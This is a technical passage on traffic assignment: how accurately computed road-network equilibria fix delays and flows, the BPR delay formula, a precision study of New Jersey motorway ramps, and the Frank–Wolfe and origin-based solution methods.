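The bound is still cautious. In Pigou's network it requires a potential gap of about 1.2·10⁻⁵ for ε = 0.01, although 0.005 would be enough. The square-root term covers the case where the equilibrium flow f̂ itself has a large gap at the delays of g, as happened with the linear pair. That cannot happen here, because road 1 is quicker whenever road 2 has traffic, and f̂ puts all traffic on road 1.

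### Flows that the minimum leaves open

In Pigou's network, the traffic on road 2 is still determined, but only through road 1. The delay on road 1 is within √(2p) of its equilibrium value. Because that delay equals the traffic on road 1, and the remaining traffic takes road 2, the traffic on road 2 is also within √(2p) of its equilibrium value.

If the demand rises to 2 and there is a third road that also always takes 1 hour, road 1 carries 1 unit at equilibrium and the other unit can split between roads 2 and 3 in any way. Every such split has the same potential and an equilibrium gap of zero, and every driver takes 1 hour. A planner who computes an exact minimiser of Φ therefore still knows only that road 3 will carry between 0 and 1 unit. A bound on flows such as Lemma 3.5 cannot hold here with any constant.

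A tiny change in the network can also move all of the undetermined traffic. If road 2 becomes a second slower than road 3, its whole share moves to road 3, and if road 2 then becomes a second quicker than road 3, all of that traffic moves back. No trip's travel time changes by more than a second. *A Combinatorial Characterization of Immunity to the Strong Braess Paradox* (2026) proves a general version of this contrast between travel times and flows. When the delay functions of a sequence of networks converge to those of a limit network, the equilibrium travel times converge to those of the limit network. The equilibrium flows are also guaranteed to converge if every delay function in the limit network is strictly increasing.

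Constant delays are common in planning models, which often connect each zone of a city to the road network with artificial links whose delay is always zero. Li, Chen and Jin count 3,650 zero-delay links among the 39,018 in a regional model of Chicago, and 9,802 among the 40,003 in one of Philadelphia. The small test networks of Sioux Falls and Anaheim have none.

Inverse-continuity on every road would determine the flows, but it would not make them converge faster. Both conditions hold for the delays x and 1 + y from the previous section, yet putting s units on the wrong road produces an equilibrium gap of only 2s². As in Pigou's network, each additional correct digit in the flows therefore requires a gap 100 times smaller.

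### A small equilibrium gap can hide a large change in total delay

A solver usually reports the equilibrium gap, and Wu and Möhring derive bounds from it in their Lemma 1. Their ε is the equilibrium gap itself, and they start from the same inequality as Lemma 3.5,

Σ (g_e − f̂_e)·Δ_e ≤ ε.

Lemma 3.5 then uses inverse-continuity to bound the flows, whereas Wu and Möhring use the Lipschitz condition to bound the delays. If the delay on road e differs from its equilibrium value by |Δ_e|, the traffic must differ by at least |Δ_e|/K, so each term is at least Δ_e²/K. Every delay is therefore within √(Kε) of its equilibrium value. On a network with m roads, the quickest time for each origin-destination pair is within m·√(Kε), and the total delay is within m·√(Kε)·D + ε.

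The paper uses Pigou's network to prove that the square root is necessary. Putting 1 − √ε of the traffic on road 1 and √ε on road 2 gives an equilibrium gap of exactly ε. The delay on road 1 is then √ε below its equilibrium value, and the total delay is (1 − √ε)² + √ε = 1 − √ε + ε, compared with 1 at equilibrium. For ε = 0.01, a tenth of the drivers are on road 2 and the total delay is 0.91, which is 9% too low.

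The total changes so much because drivers who take road 2 mainly affect other people's travel times. These √ε drivers each spend √ε hours more than drivers on road 1, which adds up to only ε. Each driver who stays on road 1 saves √ε hours because it has less traffic, but the equilibrium gap does not count that saving.

The same flow would be an exact equilibrium if road 2 took 1 − √ε hours instead of 1. A gap of 0.0001 hours can therefore have the same effect on the traffic as an error of 0.01 hours in a delay function.

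Wu and Möhring prove the lemma to study how errors in a planner's data affect the *price of anarchy*, the total delay at equilibrium divided by the smallest possible total delay. In Pigou's network it is 4/3, because the smallest total delay is 0.75, reached by sending half of the traffic along each road. Suppose the demands and delay functions are wrong by at most a small amount δ. If the delay functions are Lipschitz, the price of anarchy is wrong by at most a constant times √δ. If every delay function is either constant or has a strictly positive slope throughout, as in Pigou's network, the error is at most a constant times δ. The constants depend on the network, and Wu and Möhring prove that no single constant works for all demands and delay functions.

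### Ties between routes

Pigou's network is a bad case because the unused road takes exactly as long as the used one at equilibrium. Suppose road 2 always takes 1.1 hours instead. Everyone still uses road 1 at equilibrium, but if z drivers take road 2, each loses 0.1 + z hours, and the gap is 0.1z + z². An equilibrium gap of 10⁻⁶ then allows an error of only 0.00001 in the delay of road 1, compared with 0.001 in Pigou's network. Once the gap is small compared with the square of the difference between the two roads' equilibrium travel times, the error is proportional to the gap rather than its square root.

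The gap alone does not show which case a solver is in. Li, Chen and Jin derive an interval that is certain to contain the total delay at equilibrium and is computable from any feasible flow g. Let G be the equilibrium gap of g. For linear delays, let ψ² be the sum over all roads e of the slope of the delay times g_e², where g_e is the traffic on road e. (For curved delays they use the slope of a chord.) The total delay at equilibrium differs from that of g by Σ g_e·Δ_e plus a part of the gap, where Δ_e is the slope times the error in the traffic. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality therefore bounds the size of the sum by ψ√G. The upper end of the interval is the total delay of g plus ψ√G. The lower end is the total delay on quickest routes, minus ψ√G, plus G, as long as ψ is at least 2√G.

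In Pigou's network with a tenth of the drivers on road 2, G = 0.01 and ψ = 0.9, so the interval runs from 0.82 to 1. The true value is 1, the upper end of the interval.

The true value can also lie at the lower end of the interval. Suppose one unit of traffic has to use a road with delay x, while a second unit can choose between that road and a bypass that always takes 1 hour. At equilibrium the second group takes the bypass, every trip lasts 1 hour and the total is 2. If 0.1 of the second group take the shared road, its delay rises to 1.1. The gap is again 0.01, but the total on quickest routes is 2.1, above the true value of 2. With ψ = 1.1, the lower end of the interval is 2.1 − 0.11 + 0.01 = 2. Using networks like these two, Li, Chen and Jin prove that no rule based only on G and ψ can give a narrower interval that always contains the true value.

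The intervals are much wider than the errors that occur in practice. In one test on the Chicago and Philadelphia models, Li, Chen and Jin estimated how much time each of a set of road schemes would save. The guaranteed error was at least 117 times the error they observed against a high-accuracy solution, and the median ratio was 14,000. They say this is because the worst case requires ties between used and unused routes, and other errors in the flow change the gap in proportion to their size. A narrower guarantee would need more information, such as how much slower the unused routes are at equilibrium.

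### Drivers who accept slightly slower routes

Cheng and Jiang also ask how far the total delay can move from its equilibrium value if drivers tolerate slightly slower routes. They have in mind a navigation app that steers drivers onto routes that are good for everyone. Their ε limits the ratio of the delay on the slowest used route to that on the quickest.

They state that in a single Pigou network the total delay can fall only by an amount of order ε. Wu and Möhring get √ε from the same network. Both are right because they measure the same flow differently.

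| Share of drivers on road 2 | Total delay | Equilibrium gap (Wu and Möhring) | Excess of the slowest used route over the quickest (Cheng and Jiang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 0.9901 | 0.0001 | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 0.9990 | 0.000001 | 0.10% |

When a share z of drivers takes road 2, the total delay falls by about z, but each of those drivers loses z hours. Cheng and Jiang measure that loss relative to the length of the trip, which gives about z. Wu and Möhring multiply it by the share of drivers on road 2, which gives z².

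A square root reappears in Cheng and Jiang's measure when the trip is long. Their chain consists of ten Pigou networks, each with the flow in the first row of the table, and each driver takes the constant road exactly once. A driver loses a tenth of an hour at one stage, as in the single network, but this is only 1.1% of the trip. The saving occurs at every stage, so it remains 9%.

With h stages, 1/h of the drivers take the constant road at each stage. The quickest trip then takes h − 1 hours, the trips drivers make take h − 1 + 1/h hours, and a trip at equilibrium takes h hours. So ε = 1/(h(h − 1)), and the relative saving compared with equilibrium is 1/h − 1/h², or about √ε.

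### How much the total delay can change

For polynomial delays of degree d with nonnegative coefficients, Cheng and Jiang prove that the total delay can fall or rise by a relative amount of about √(dε) for small ε, regardless of the network's size or the number of origin-destination pairs. For linear delays, the bound can be checked in a few lines.

Let C be the total delay at equilibrium. When we evaluate f̂ at the delays of g, its total delay falls by tC, to (1 − t)C. Every used route in g takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the quickest, so at these delays the total delay of g is at most 1 + ε times that of f̂. Let R be the total delay of g minus that of f̂, both at the delays of g. Then R is at most ε(1 − t)C.

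The variational inequality also gives a lower bound on R, namely Σ (g_e − f̂_e)·Δ_e. If a linear delay falls by a fraction q, the traffic on that road must have fallen by at least the same fraction, so the road contributes at least q² times its share of C to the sum. Since the average of squares is at least the square of the average, R is at least t²C.

Together the two bounds give t² ≤ ε(1 − t), so t is at most about √ε. The total delay of g is (1 − t)C + R, which is at least (1 − t + t²)C. For the chain of ten networks, ε is 1/90, so t is at most 0.1 and the total delay is at least 0.91C. The chain reaches this bound, so no network with linear delays can have a total delay below 0.91C at the same tolerance.

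With delays of degree d, the traffic on a road may fall by only about q/d when its delay falls by q. The first condition then becomes roughly t²/d ≤ ε, so t ≤ √(dε). For d = 4 and ε = 0.01, this approximate bound is 20%, and the exact bound on the fall is about 17%.

### Networks built in series and in parallel

A chain of Pigou networks is *series-parallel*, meaning you can build it from single roads by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. For such a network with one origin, one destination and at most h roads on any route, Cheng and Jiang prove that the total delay falls by at most about hε when ε is small.

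This fits the square root because the chain had to get longer as ε shrank. With ten stages and ε = 0.001, the largest possible saving is about 1%. To save 3% at that tolerance, the chain needs 32 stages.

The proof follows the traffic through the parts of the network. If a part that splits into two parallel branches carries at least as much traffic as at equilibrium, so does at least one of its branches. Following such branches leads to roads whose delays are no lower than at equilibrium. Each time two parts join end to end, the delays of the used routes through them may differ by the drivers' tolerance, and these differences add up over at most h roads. So every route in g takes at least 1/(1 + hε) times as long as a trip at equilibrium.

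Kleer and Schäfer showed in 2017 that the total delay on a series-parallel network can rise by at most a factor of 1 + ε. By a similar argument, some route takes no longer than a trip at equilibrium, whatever the drivers do; no used route takes more than 1 + ε times as long as that route. Two roads with constant delays 1 and 1 + ε reach this bound if everyone takes the slower one.

The square root can arise without long routes if the network is not series-parallel. Cheng and Jiang use enlarged versions of the network in Braess's paradox, in which no route has more than three roads. In one of them, junctions v₁ to v₉ lie near the origin and w₁ to w₉ near the destination. The road from the origin to v_i has delay 0.9·i·x, and the road from w_i to the destination has delay 0.9·(10 − i)·x. The link from v_i to w_i takes no time. The links from the origin to w₁, from v₉ to the destination, and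 from every other v_i to w_(i+1) always take 0.1 hours.

At equilibrium a ninth of the traffic passes through each v_i and w_i, and every trip takes i/10 + (10 − i)/10 = 1 hour. If the drivers instead spread evenly over the ten routes that use one of the 0.1-hour links, each congestible road carries a tenth of the traffic and every trip takes 0.91 hours. A driver who switched to the free links would then take 0.9 hours. Each trip is therefore 1.1% longer than one over the free links but 9% shorter than at equilibrium, as in the chain of ten Pigou networks.

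If we replace the factor 0.9 in the delays by 1, spreading evenly over the ten routes becomes the equilibrium, and each trip takes 1 hour. When everyone moves to the nine routes with free links, each trip takes 1.11 hours, while the quickest route takes 1.1. So drivers who accept a loss of 1% end up with trips 11% longer than at equilibrium. Drivers with the same small tolerance can do much better or much worse than at equilibrium, depending on which of the nearly equal routes they choose.

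All of these limits on the saving depend on the degree d, except the one for series-parallel networks. When Cheng and Jiang let the degree grow with the size of the enlarged Braess networks, the total delay falls towards zero as a fraction of its equilibrium value, however small the drivers' tolerance. On a series-parallel network, the total delay stays above 1/(1 + hε) of its equilibrium value for any continuous nondecreasing delay functions.

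## The standard road-traffic formula: a delay that starts out flat

Most traffic models use the same formula for the delay on every road:

l(x) = t₀·(1 + 0.15·(x/c)⁴).

Here t₀ is the travel time on the empty road and c is the road's capacity. According to *Flow-Through Tensors* (2025), this formula is the most frequently used delay function.

The delay always rises with traffic, so the equilibrium edge flow is unique, which it need not be when delays are constant. But the delay rises very little at first. A road at a tenth of its capacity takes only 0.0015% longer to drive than an empty one.

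### Where the formula came from

The US Bureau of Public Roads set out the formula in its *Traffic Assignment Manual for Application with a Large, High Speed Computer* (1964). The Bureau's programs assigned all the traffic between each origin and destination to the quickest route, compared the traffic on each road with the road's capacity, and then used the formula to correct the road's speed.

The manual works through a one-mile road with a capacity of 32,000 vehicles a day and a speed of 40 miles per hour at that capacity, so traffic at capacity takes 1.50 minutes. The formula adds 15% at capacity, so the empty road takes 0.87 times as long, or 1.31 minutes. If the program puts 50,000 vehicles on the road, the formula gives 2.48 minutes. For the next round, the program moves only a quarter of the way from 1.50 to 2.48 minutes, to 1.745 minutes, because the Bureau had found that this prevents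 large swings in traffic. The Bureau also found that accuracy hardly improved after four rounds.

Planners can fill in the formula with very little data. Boyles and colleagues take t₀ to be the length of the road divided by its speed limit, and c to be the number of lanes times a standard value, such as 2100 vehicles an hour for a motorway lane. Fitting a separate function to observations of each road would be ideal, but many roads have no sensors, and measurements in congested traffic scatter widely. Sensors also count only the vehicles that get through, so they miss the rest of the demand.

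The capacity in the 1964 formula is the "practical capacity", an obsolete measure equal to about 80% of the largest flow a road can sustain. Boyles and colleagues warn that many modellers use 0.15 and 4 with the true capacity and so underestimate congestion. On a road carrying its true capacity, the correct calculation adds 0.15·(1/0.8)⁴, or 37%, to the travel time, while the mistaken one adds 15%.

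Boyles and colleagues also list parameters that Horowitz (in 1991) and Dowling and colleagues (in 1997) recommended for use with the true capacity.

| Parameters | Coefficient | Exponent | Added time at half of capacity | Added time at capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 formula, converted to true capacity | 0.37 | 4 | 2.3% | 37% |
| Horowitz, motorways | 0.83 | 5.5 | 1.8% | 83% |
| Dowling, motorways | 0.20 | 10 | 0.02% | 20% |
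| Dowling, main urban roads | 0.05 | 10 | 0.005% | 5% |

*Traffic assignment models. Numerical aspects* (2020) gives 4 as the usual exponent and a range of 0.15 to 2 for the coefficient, depending on the type of road. *Congestion Reduction in EV Charger Placement Using Traffic Equilibrium Models* (2025) describes a way to fit all four parameters, including t₀ and c. A queue simulator produces travel times for each road at many levels of traffic, and a least-squares fit finds the parameters that best match them. Any exponent above 1 makes the slope zero on an empty road, whatever the other fitted values.

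### A fifth root instead of a square root

Because of that zero slope, the formula is not inverse-continuous for any K, and the assumptions of Bhaskar and colleagues exclude it. It is still Lipschitz as long as traffic is bounded, so a small potential gap guarantees a small equilibrium gap and accurate delays, as in Pigou's network, and only the guarantee for the flows becomes weaker.

For x ≥ y ≥ 0, write x as (x − y) + y. The fourth power of a sum of nonnegative numbers is at least the sum of their fourth powers, so x⁴ − y⁴ ≥ (x − y)⁴. Multiplying by x − y gives

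(x − y)(x⁴ − y⁴) ≥ |x − y|⁵,

and by symmetry this also holds when y is larger. Paul, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing*, prove the same inequality for any exponent p ≥ 1, with p + 1 in place of 5.

Let G be the equilibrium gap of a feasible flow g, let f̂ be the equilibrium, and write a road's delay as a + b·x⁴, so that b = 0.15·t₀/c⁴. The proof of Lemma 3.5 showed that the products (g_e − f̂_e)(l_e(g_e) − l_e(f̂_e)) add up to at most G and that none is negative. Each product is now at least b·|g_e − f̂_e|⁵, so

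|g_e − f̂_e| ≤ (G/b)^(1/5).

An example with two roads shows that the fifth root is unavoidable. One unit of traffic chooses between road 1, which always takes 1 hour, and road 2, which takes 1 + x⁴ hours when it carries x units. At equilibrium everyone uses road 1. If z units use road 2, each of those drivers takes z⁴ hours longer than on road 1, so the equilibrium gap is z⁵. With a tenth of the traffic on road 2, the gap is only 10⁻⁵, and the delay on road 2 is 10⁻⁴ hours, about a third of a second, above its equilibrium value.

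| Equilibrium gap | Traffic on road 2, delay 1 + x⁴ | Error in the delay of road 2 | Traffic on road 2 if its delay were 1 + x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.003 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.00001 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.001 | 10⁻¹² | 0.00000003 |

Each additional correct digit in the flows requires a gap 100,000 times smaller. With a delay of 1 + x¹⁰, a gap of 10⁻⁵ would allow 35% of the traffic to take the wrong road.

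The delays and the total travel time are very accurate in this example, because misplaced traffic on a road adds little to the potential only while the road's delay is nearly flat. The error in the traffic volumes matters to a planner who needs them, for instance to estimate street noise or toll income.

The flows are just as sensitive to small changes in the network. A toll worth 10⁻⁴ hours on road 1 moves a tenth of the traffic to road 2, because drivers switch until x⁴ equals the toll. Paul and colleagues prove that in networks where every delay has the form a + b·x^p with b > 0, changing the tolls by δ changes the flows by at most a constant times the p-th root of δ.

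### Roads that carry traffic

The fifth root applies only near zero traffic. Factoring the difference of fourth powers gives

(x − y)(x⁴ − y⁴) = (x − y)²·(x³ + x²y + xy² + y³).

If both flows are at least u, the last factor is at least 4u³, and the bound on the error becomes √(G/(4b·u³)), which again grows as the square root of G. Paul and colleagues use the same idea for tolls, showing that if every road whose traffic changes keeps at least some fixed positive amount of traffic, the flows change at most in proportion to the tolls.

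For the equilibrium gap, it is enough that one of the two flows is positive, because the last factor is never smaller than the cube of the larger flow. Hence

|g_e − f̂_e| ≤ √(G/(b·g_e³)),

which a solver can compute without knowing the equilibrium. In the example, with 0.1 units on road 2 and a gap of 10⁻⁵, this gives √(10⁻⁵/10⁻³) = 0.1, exactly the true error.

Suppose road 1 always takes 1.0625 hours instead of 1. Then half of the traffic uses road 2 at equilibrium, since (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625. A gap of 10⁻⁵ guarantees an error of at most about 0.009. The actual error is about 0.00004, because the delay curves cross at an angle, so misplaced traffic adds time in proportion to the amount misplaced. For the same gap, the flows are about 2500 times more accurate than when road 1 takes 1 hour.

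### Adding a small linear term

A natural remedy is to add λx to every delay, with a small positive λ. Every slope is then at least λ, so inverse-continuity holds with K = 1/λ and the square-root bound applies everywhere. However, the bound now measures distance to the altered network's equilibrium, which may be some distance from the original network's equilibrium.

In the example, road 1 now takes 1 + λ(1 − x) hours and road 2 takes 1 + λx + x⁴. The two times are equal when x⁴ = λ(1 − 2x). With λ = 0.01, road 2 carries 26% of the traffic instead of none, and with λ = 0.0001 it still carries 9.5%. The error shrinks only roughly in proportion to the fourth root of λ.

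The drivers lose little time by this. Each takes a quickest route in the altered network, and the extra terms add at most λhD to any route, where h is the number of roads on the longest route and D is the total demand. So under the original delays, no driver's route is more than λhD slower than the quickest one. With λ = 0.01 that limit is 0.01 hours, and the drivers on road 2 lose 0.0047 hours.

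λ has to be about 10⁻⁸ to bring the flows within 0.01 of the true ones. At x = 0.01 the slope of x⁴ is 4·10⁻⁶, so a linear term that small makes almost no difference.

The term also improves the standard bound on the number of steps, but only if λ is large enough for the term to change the potential by more than the target accuracy p. Gasnikov and colleagues give the standard rates for gradient descent without constraints. If the slope of a function is L-Lipschitz and the starting point is a distance R from the minimum, the method needs of order LR²/p steps to come within p of the minimum. If the function is also strongly convex with constant λ, it needs of order (L/λ)·ln(LR²/p). With L = 4, R = 1 and p = 10⁻⁸, the first figure is 400 million, and the second is about 8000 for λ = 0.01. But λ = 0.01 can change the potential by up to 0.005. If λ is small enough to keep this change below p,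 L/λ is at least L/(2p), and the advantage disappears.

The term is more useful when delays are constant and the equilibrium is not unique. As λ goes to zero, the solution approaches the equilibrium with the smallest sum of squared flows. For two roads with the same constant delay, this is the even split, so a solver at least returns the same answer each time.

Another option is a different formula. Spiess (1990), in *Conical Volume-Delay Functions*, objected to "inherent drawbacks" of the Bureau's formula and proposed one based on a hyperbola. With r = x/c and the exponent 4, Spiess's delay is

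t₀·(2 + √(16(1 − r)² + 49/36) − 4(1 − r) − 7/6).

Like t₀(1 + r⁴), it equals t₀ on an empty road and 2t₀ at capacity. But its slope is 0.16·t₀/c at r = 0 and increases from there, so it is inverse-continuous. If road 2 in the example had this delay, with t₀ = c = 1, a gap of 10⁻⁵ would allow less than 1% of the traffic on the wrong road, compared with 10% under t₀(1 + r⁴). However, the two formulas model light traffic differently, and only measurements on real roads can show which is more accurate.

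### An equilibrium enclosed to nine digits

Interval arithmetic can guarantee the accuracy of a flow without a bound based on the gap. In this method, a program calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, and each operation returns a range that contains every possible result. For example, if x lies between 0.72 and 0.73, then x⁴ lies between 0.2687 and 0.2840. *An Exact Counterexample to Affine-Like Price-of-Anarchy Shape in Quartic BPR Routing* (D'Ambrosio, 2026) uses interval arithmetic to find a box that provably contains the equilibrium of a small network with delays a + b·x⁴.

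The test that D'Ambrosio uses, the Krawczyk operator, is easiest to follow with one unknown. Suppose one unit of traffic chooses between a road with delay x⁴ and a road with delay 1 − x, where x is the traffic on the first road. The delays are equal at equilibrium, so H(x) = x⁴ + x − 1 is zero. To check that the solution lies between 0.72 and 0.73, we start at the midpoint, 0.725, where H is 0.00128 and its slope is 2.524. One Newton step gives 0.725 − 0.00128/2.524 = 0.724492.

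This step treats the slope as constant. Across the interval, the slope stays within 1.3% of its midpoint value, and no point is more than 0.005 from the midpoint, so the step is off by at most 1.3% of 0.005, or 0.000065. Any solution in the interval must therefore lie between 0.72442 and 0.72456. Because this range lies strictly inside the original interval, a theorem guarantees that the original interval contains exactly one solution. A second round reduces the uncertainty to about 10⁻⁸.

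With several unknowns, the test uses a box instead of an interval and a matrix of slopes instead of a single slope. The test fails when the slope is zero at the solution, as it is for the roads with delays 1 and 1 + x⁴.

D'Ambrosio's network has five junctions and six roads. Every driver first crosses a shared road, which does not affect the choice of route. The other five roads form the network of Braess's paradox. One route uses roads 1 and 2, another uses roads 3 and 4, and the third uses roads 1, 5 and 4. At a demand of 17, the equilibrium looks like this:

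| Road | Delay function | Traffic | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17/3 + (13/896)·x⁴ | 13.561 | 496.3 |
| 2 | 236 + (38/5)·x⁴ | 11.746 | 144,889.8 |
| 3 | 1280 + (17/80)·x⁴ | 3.439 | 1,309.7 |
| 4 | 5504/7 + 188·x⁴ | 5.254 | 144,076.4 |
| 5 | 424/7 + (208/3)·x⁴ | 1.815 | 813.4 |

After the shared road, all three routes take about 145,386 units of time. Since the demand is fixed, two of the route flows determine the third, and the equality of the three route delays gives two equations. The Krawczyk test proves that they have exactly one solution in a small box, which puts the three route flows in these ranges:

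- Roads 1 and 2: between 11.745703474 and 11.745703476.
- Roads 3 and 4: between 3.439049651 and 3.439049654.
- Roads 1, 5 and 4: between 1.815246870 and 1.815246875.

All three flows are positive and all three routes take the same time, so the solution is the Wardrop equilibrium. The program calculates with exact fractions, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof.

The bound based on the gap would be a poor way to reach this accuracy. To determine the traffic on road 5 to within 2.5·10⁻⁹, it would need an equilibrium gap of about 3·10⁻¹⁵, which ordinary computer arithmetic cannot resolve when the total delay in the network is about 2·10⁸.

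D'Ambrosio needed this precision to study how the price of anarchy changes with demand. For linear delays, Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini had proved that the price of anarchy cannot rise to a peak and fall again while the set of quickest routes stays the same. In this network all three routes remain in use as demand grows from 17 to 24, but the price of anarchy rises from 1.00000899 at 17 to 1.00001010 at 21, then falls to 1.00000887 at 24. The result therefore does not extend to delays with a fourth power. The rise is only about a millionth because the shared road, which takes at least 12.8 million units of time, accounts for nearly all the travel time of every trip.

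## Two new motorway ramps in New Jersey: how precise a computed equilibrium must be

Drivers going east on the I-295 motorway in New Jersey could not turn south onto SR-42. They had to leave I-295 early and reach SR-42 over ordinary streets. Planners proposed two ramps, one for this turn and one for the return trip. W. Thomas Walker of the Delaware Valley Regional Planning Commission in Philadelphia computed the equilibrium traffic with and without them. The interchange lies in one corner of the region, fairly far from central Philadelphia, yet Walker's results showed substantial changes in traffic all over the region. He had to correct them heavily by hand.

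In *Convergence of Traffic Assignments*, Boyce, Ralevic-Dekic and Bar-Gera (2004) used Walker's network and trip table to study how close to equilibrium the two computed flows must be for their difference to show the effect of the ramps. The model has 39,800 road links, 1,510 zones and 14.3 million vehicle trips a day.

Comparing traffic with and without the ramps needs more precision than a single forecast, because the planner subtracts one large number from another. Suppose a road on the far side of the region carries 50,000 vehicles a day in both cases. If each computed flow is wrong by 1%, the comparison can show a change of 1000 vehicles that the ramps did not cause.

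### The relative gap

The equilibrium gap grows with the size of the city, so traffic software usually reports a *relative gap*. Boyce and colleagues divide the equilibrium gap by the best lower bound on the minimum of Φ found so far. Each flow gives one such bound, which is its value of Φ minus its equilibrium gap. In the fifty-driver example with 25 drivers on each road, Φ is 1375 and the gap is 250, so the bound is 1125 and the relative gap is 22%.

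Other authors divide by the time all drivers would need on the currently quickest routes, which is 1750 driver-minutes in the example and gives 14%. Patil, Ross and Boyles (2021), in *Convergence behavior for traffic assignment characterization metrics*, compared the two versions on six networks. The two versions are almost exactly proportional on each network, and the first is between 0.72 and 1.02 times the second, so a rule that specifies only the power of ten holds for both.

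### What the ramps required

Boyce and colleagues solved both versions of the network at relative gaps from 10% down to about 10⁻¹¹, the limit of their computer's accuracy, and treated the last pair of solutions as the true equilibria.

At a gap of 10%, the predicted change on one of the motorway links near the ramps was off by 33%. At 1%, the predictions for the links that gain traffic were still off by 4 to 8%. At 0.01%, all but one of these predictions were within 1%. Those for the links that lose traffic were slightly less accurate, with three of the four off by 1 to 3%. The predicted traffic on the ramps fell substantially as the gap shrank and settled at gaps between 0.01% and 0.001%.

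Ordinary roads were harder to predict because the ramps change their traffic by fewer vehicles. On Delsea Drive, which crosses I-295 just west of the ramps, the error in the predicted change was well over 100% at a gap of 10% and fell below 10% only at a gap of 0.01%. Tightening the gap from 1% to 0.01% could shift the predicted change on such a road by several hundred vehicles a day. Below 0.0001%, no road's predicted change moved by more than one vehicle a day.

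Boyce and colleagues therefore recommend a relative gap of 0.01%, or 10⁻⁴. They point out that the recommendation rests on one network and one table of trips. An earlier study of extra lanes on a motorway near Chicago gave similar results.

Planners rarely computed equilibria that precisely, because the usual method, Frank–Wolfe, needed hundreds of steps. The table lists the computing times on a 333 MHz workstation for a commercial Frank–Wolfe program and for the newer origin-based assignment.

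| Relative gap | Frank–Wolfe steps | Frank–Wolfe hours | Origin-based hours | Average loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 96 seconds |
| 1% | 25 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 7 seconds |
| 0.1% | 92 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.8 seconds |
| 0.01% | 534 | 13.3 | 3.4 | 0.08 seconds |
| 0.001% | more than 2000 | more than 50 | 5.8 | 0.008 seconds |

At the recommended gap, the average driver could save less than a tenth of a second by switching routes. A planner who cared only about drivers' incentives could have stopped the computation much earlier, but the extra precision makes the computed traffic volumes more accurate.

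### Frank–Wolfe, step by step

Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published their method in 1956 for quadratic optimisation problems. Applied to traffic, it repeats four steps:

1. Compute the delay on every road at the current flow f.
2. Find the quickest routes from every origin and send all demand along them. Call the resulting flow y.
3. Find the fraction λ between 0 and 1 for which Φ is smallest at f + λ(y − f).
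4. Move to that flow and start again.

The flow y is a good target because Φ falls fastest in its direction. The slope of Φ from f towards a feasible flow h is Σ l_e(f_e)(h_e − f_e), which is smallest at h = y, where it equals minus the equilibrium gap. Step 2 therefore gives the equilibrium gap, and with it the lower bound, using one multiplication per road. Step 3 is a search over the single variable λ. As Boyles and colleagues explain, the best λ makes the total travel times of the old flow and the target equal at the new delays.

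A small example shows how Frank–Wolfe gets stuck. One unit of traffic can split among three roads. Roads 1 and 2 each take x hours when they carry x units, and road 3 always takes 0.4 hours. At equilibrium, roads 1 and 2 carry 0.4 units each and road 3 carries 0.2. Roadworks then raise the time on road 3 to 1 hour. At the new equilibrium, roads 1 and 2 each carry half of the traffic, road 3 is empty, and Φ is at its minimum of 0.25. Frank–Wolfe starts from the old equilibrium.

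| Step | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 | Equilibrium gap | Lower bound on Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.308 | 0.154 | 0.231 | 0.115 |
| 2 | 0.377 | 0.515 | 0.108 | 0.138 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.509 | 0.406 | 0.085 | 0.103 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.423 | 0.506 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.504 | 0.435 | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.213 |

Φ falls at every step, but the equilibrium gap rises at first and the lower bound gets worse. This is why Boyce and colleagues divide by the best lower bound found so far, which here stays at 0.24 for many steps.

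The traffic zigzags between roads 1 and 2 while road 3 empties slowly. Road 3 still carries about 0.5% of the traffic after 100 steps, and about 0.05% after 1000. The right step would move only the drivers on road 3 and spread them over the other two roads. But a Frank–Wolfe step moves the same fraction λ of all drivers to a single road, including those who are already well placed. A large λ would empty road 3 but overload the road that receives the traffic.

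### Why each further digit takes ten times as long

Let p be the potential gap and G the equilibrium gap, which is at least p. Moving a fraction λ of the way towards y changes Φ by at most −λG + λ²C/2, where C is a constant that depends on how steeply the delays rise. Once G is below C, choosing λ = G/C lowers Φ by at least G²/(2C), which is at least p²/(2C). So 1/p grows by at least 1/(2C) at every step, and after k steps p is at most 2C/k. The three-road example shows that the method can be this slow.

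The New Jersey figures follow the same pattern. The relative gap was 0.01% after 534 steps and 0.0024% after 2000, so it was almost inversely proportional to the number of steps. Each step took about a minute and a half. At this rate a gap of 0.0001% would need about 50,000 steps, or more than seven weeks, whereas origin-based assignment reached it in 8 hours.

Boyles and colleagues add two reasons for Frank–Wolfe's slow convergence that appear only on larger networks. First, the method uses one λ for all origin-destination pairs. Pairs already near equilibrium need a small λ, which holds back pairs far from it. Second, the method can create loops that it never fully removes. Suppose the quickest route passes through junctions 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order at one step, and through 1, 3, 2 and 4 at a later one. Some drivers then travel from 2 to 3 and others from 3 to 2, which cannot both be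 part of a quickest route. Every later step multiplies the misplaced traffic by 1 − λ, so it shrinks very slowly near the solution, where λ is almost zero.

### Origin-based assignment

Hillel Bar-Gera developed origin-based assignment, a bush-based method, in a 1999 doctoral thesis. Frank–Wolfe stores only the total traffic on each road, which is not enough to identify the drivers on bad routes. Of the traffic from each origin that reaches a junction, Bar-Gera's method records the share arriving by each incoming road. The share of traffic between an origin and a destination that takes a given route is the product of these shares along the route. At most junctions, all the traffic from a given origin arrives by one road, so there is little to store.

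The method updates each origin's bush, the loop-free set of roads open to its traffic, by first dropping the roads that the traffic no longer uses. It then computes the longest time from the origin to every junction within the set, and may add a road from i to j if the longest time to i is shorter than the longest time to j. Every road in the new set therefore leads to a junction with a longer time, so the set has no loops. This restriction does not reduce accuracy, because there is always an equilibrium in which no origin's traffic forms a loop. It also orders the junctions, so most computations need only one pass through the network.

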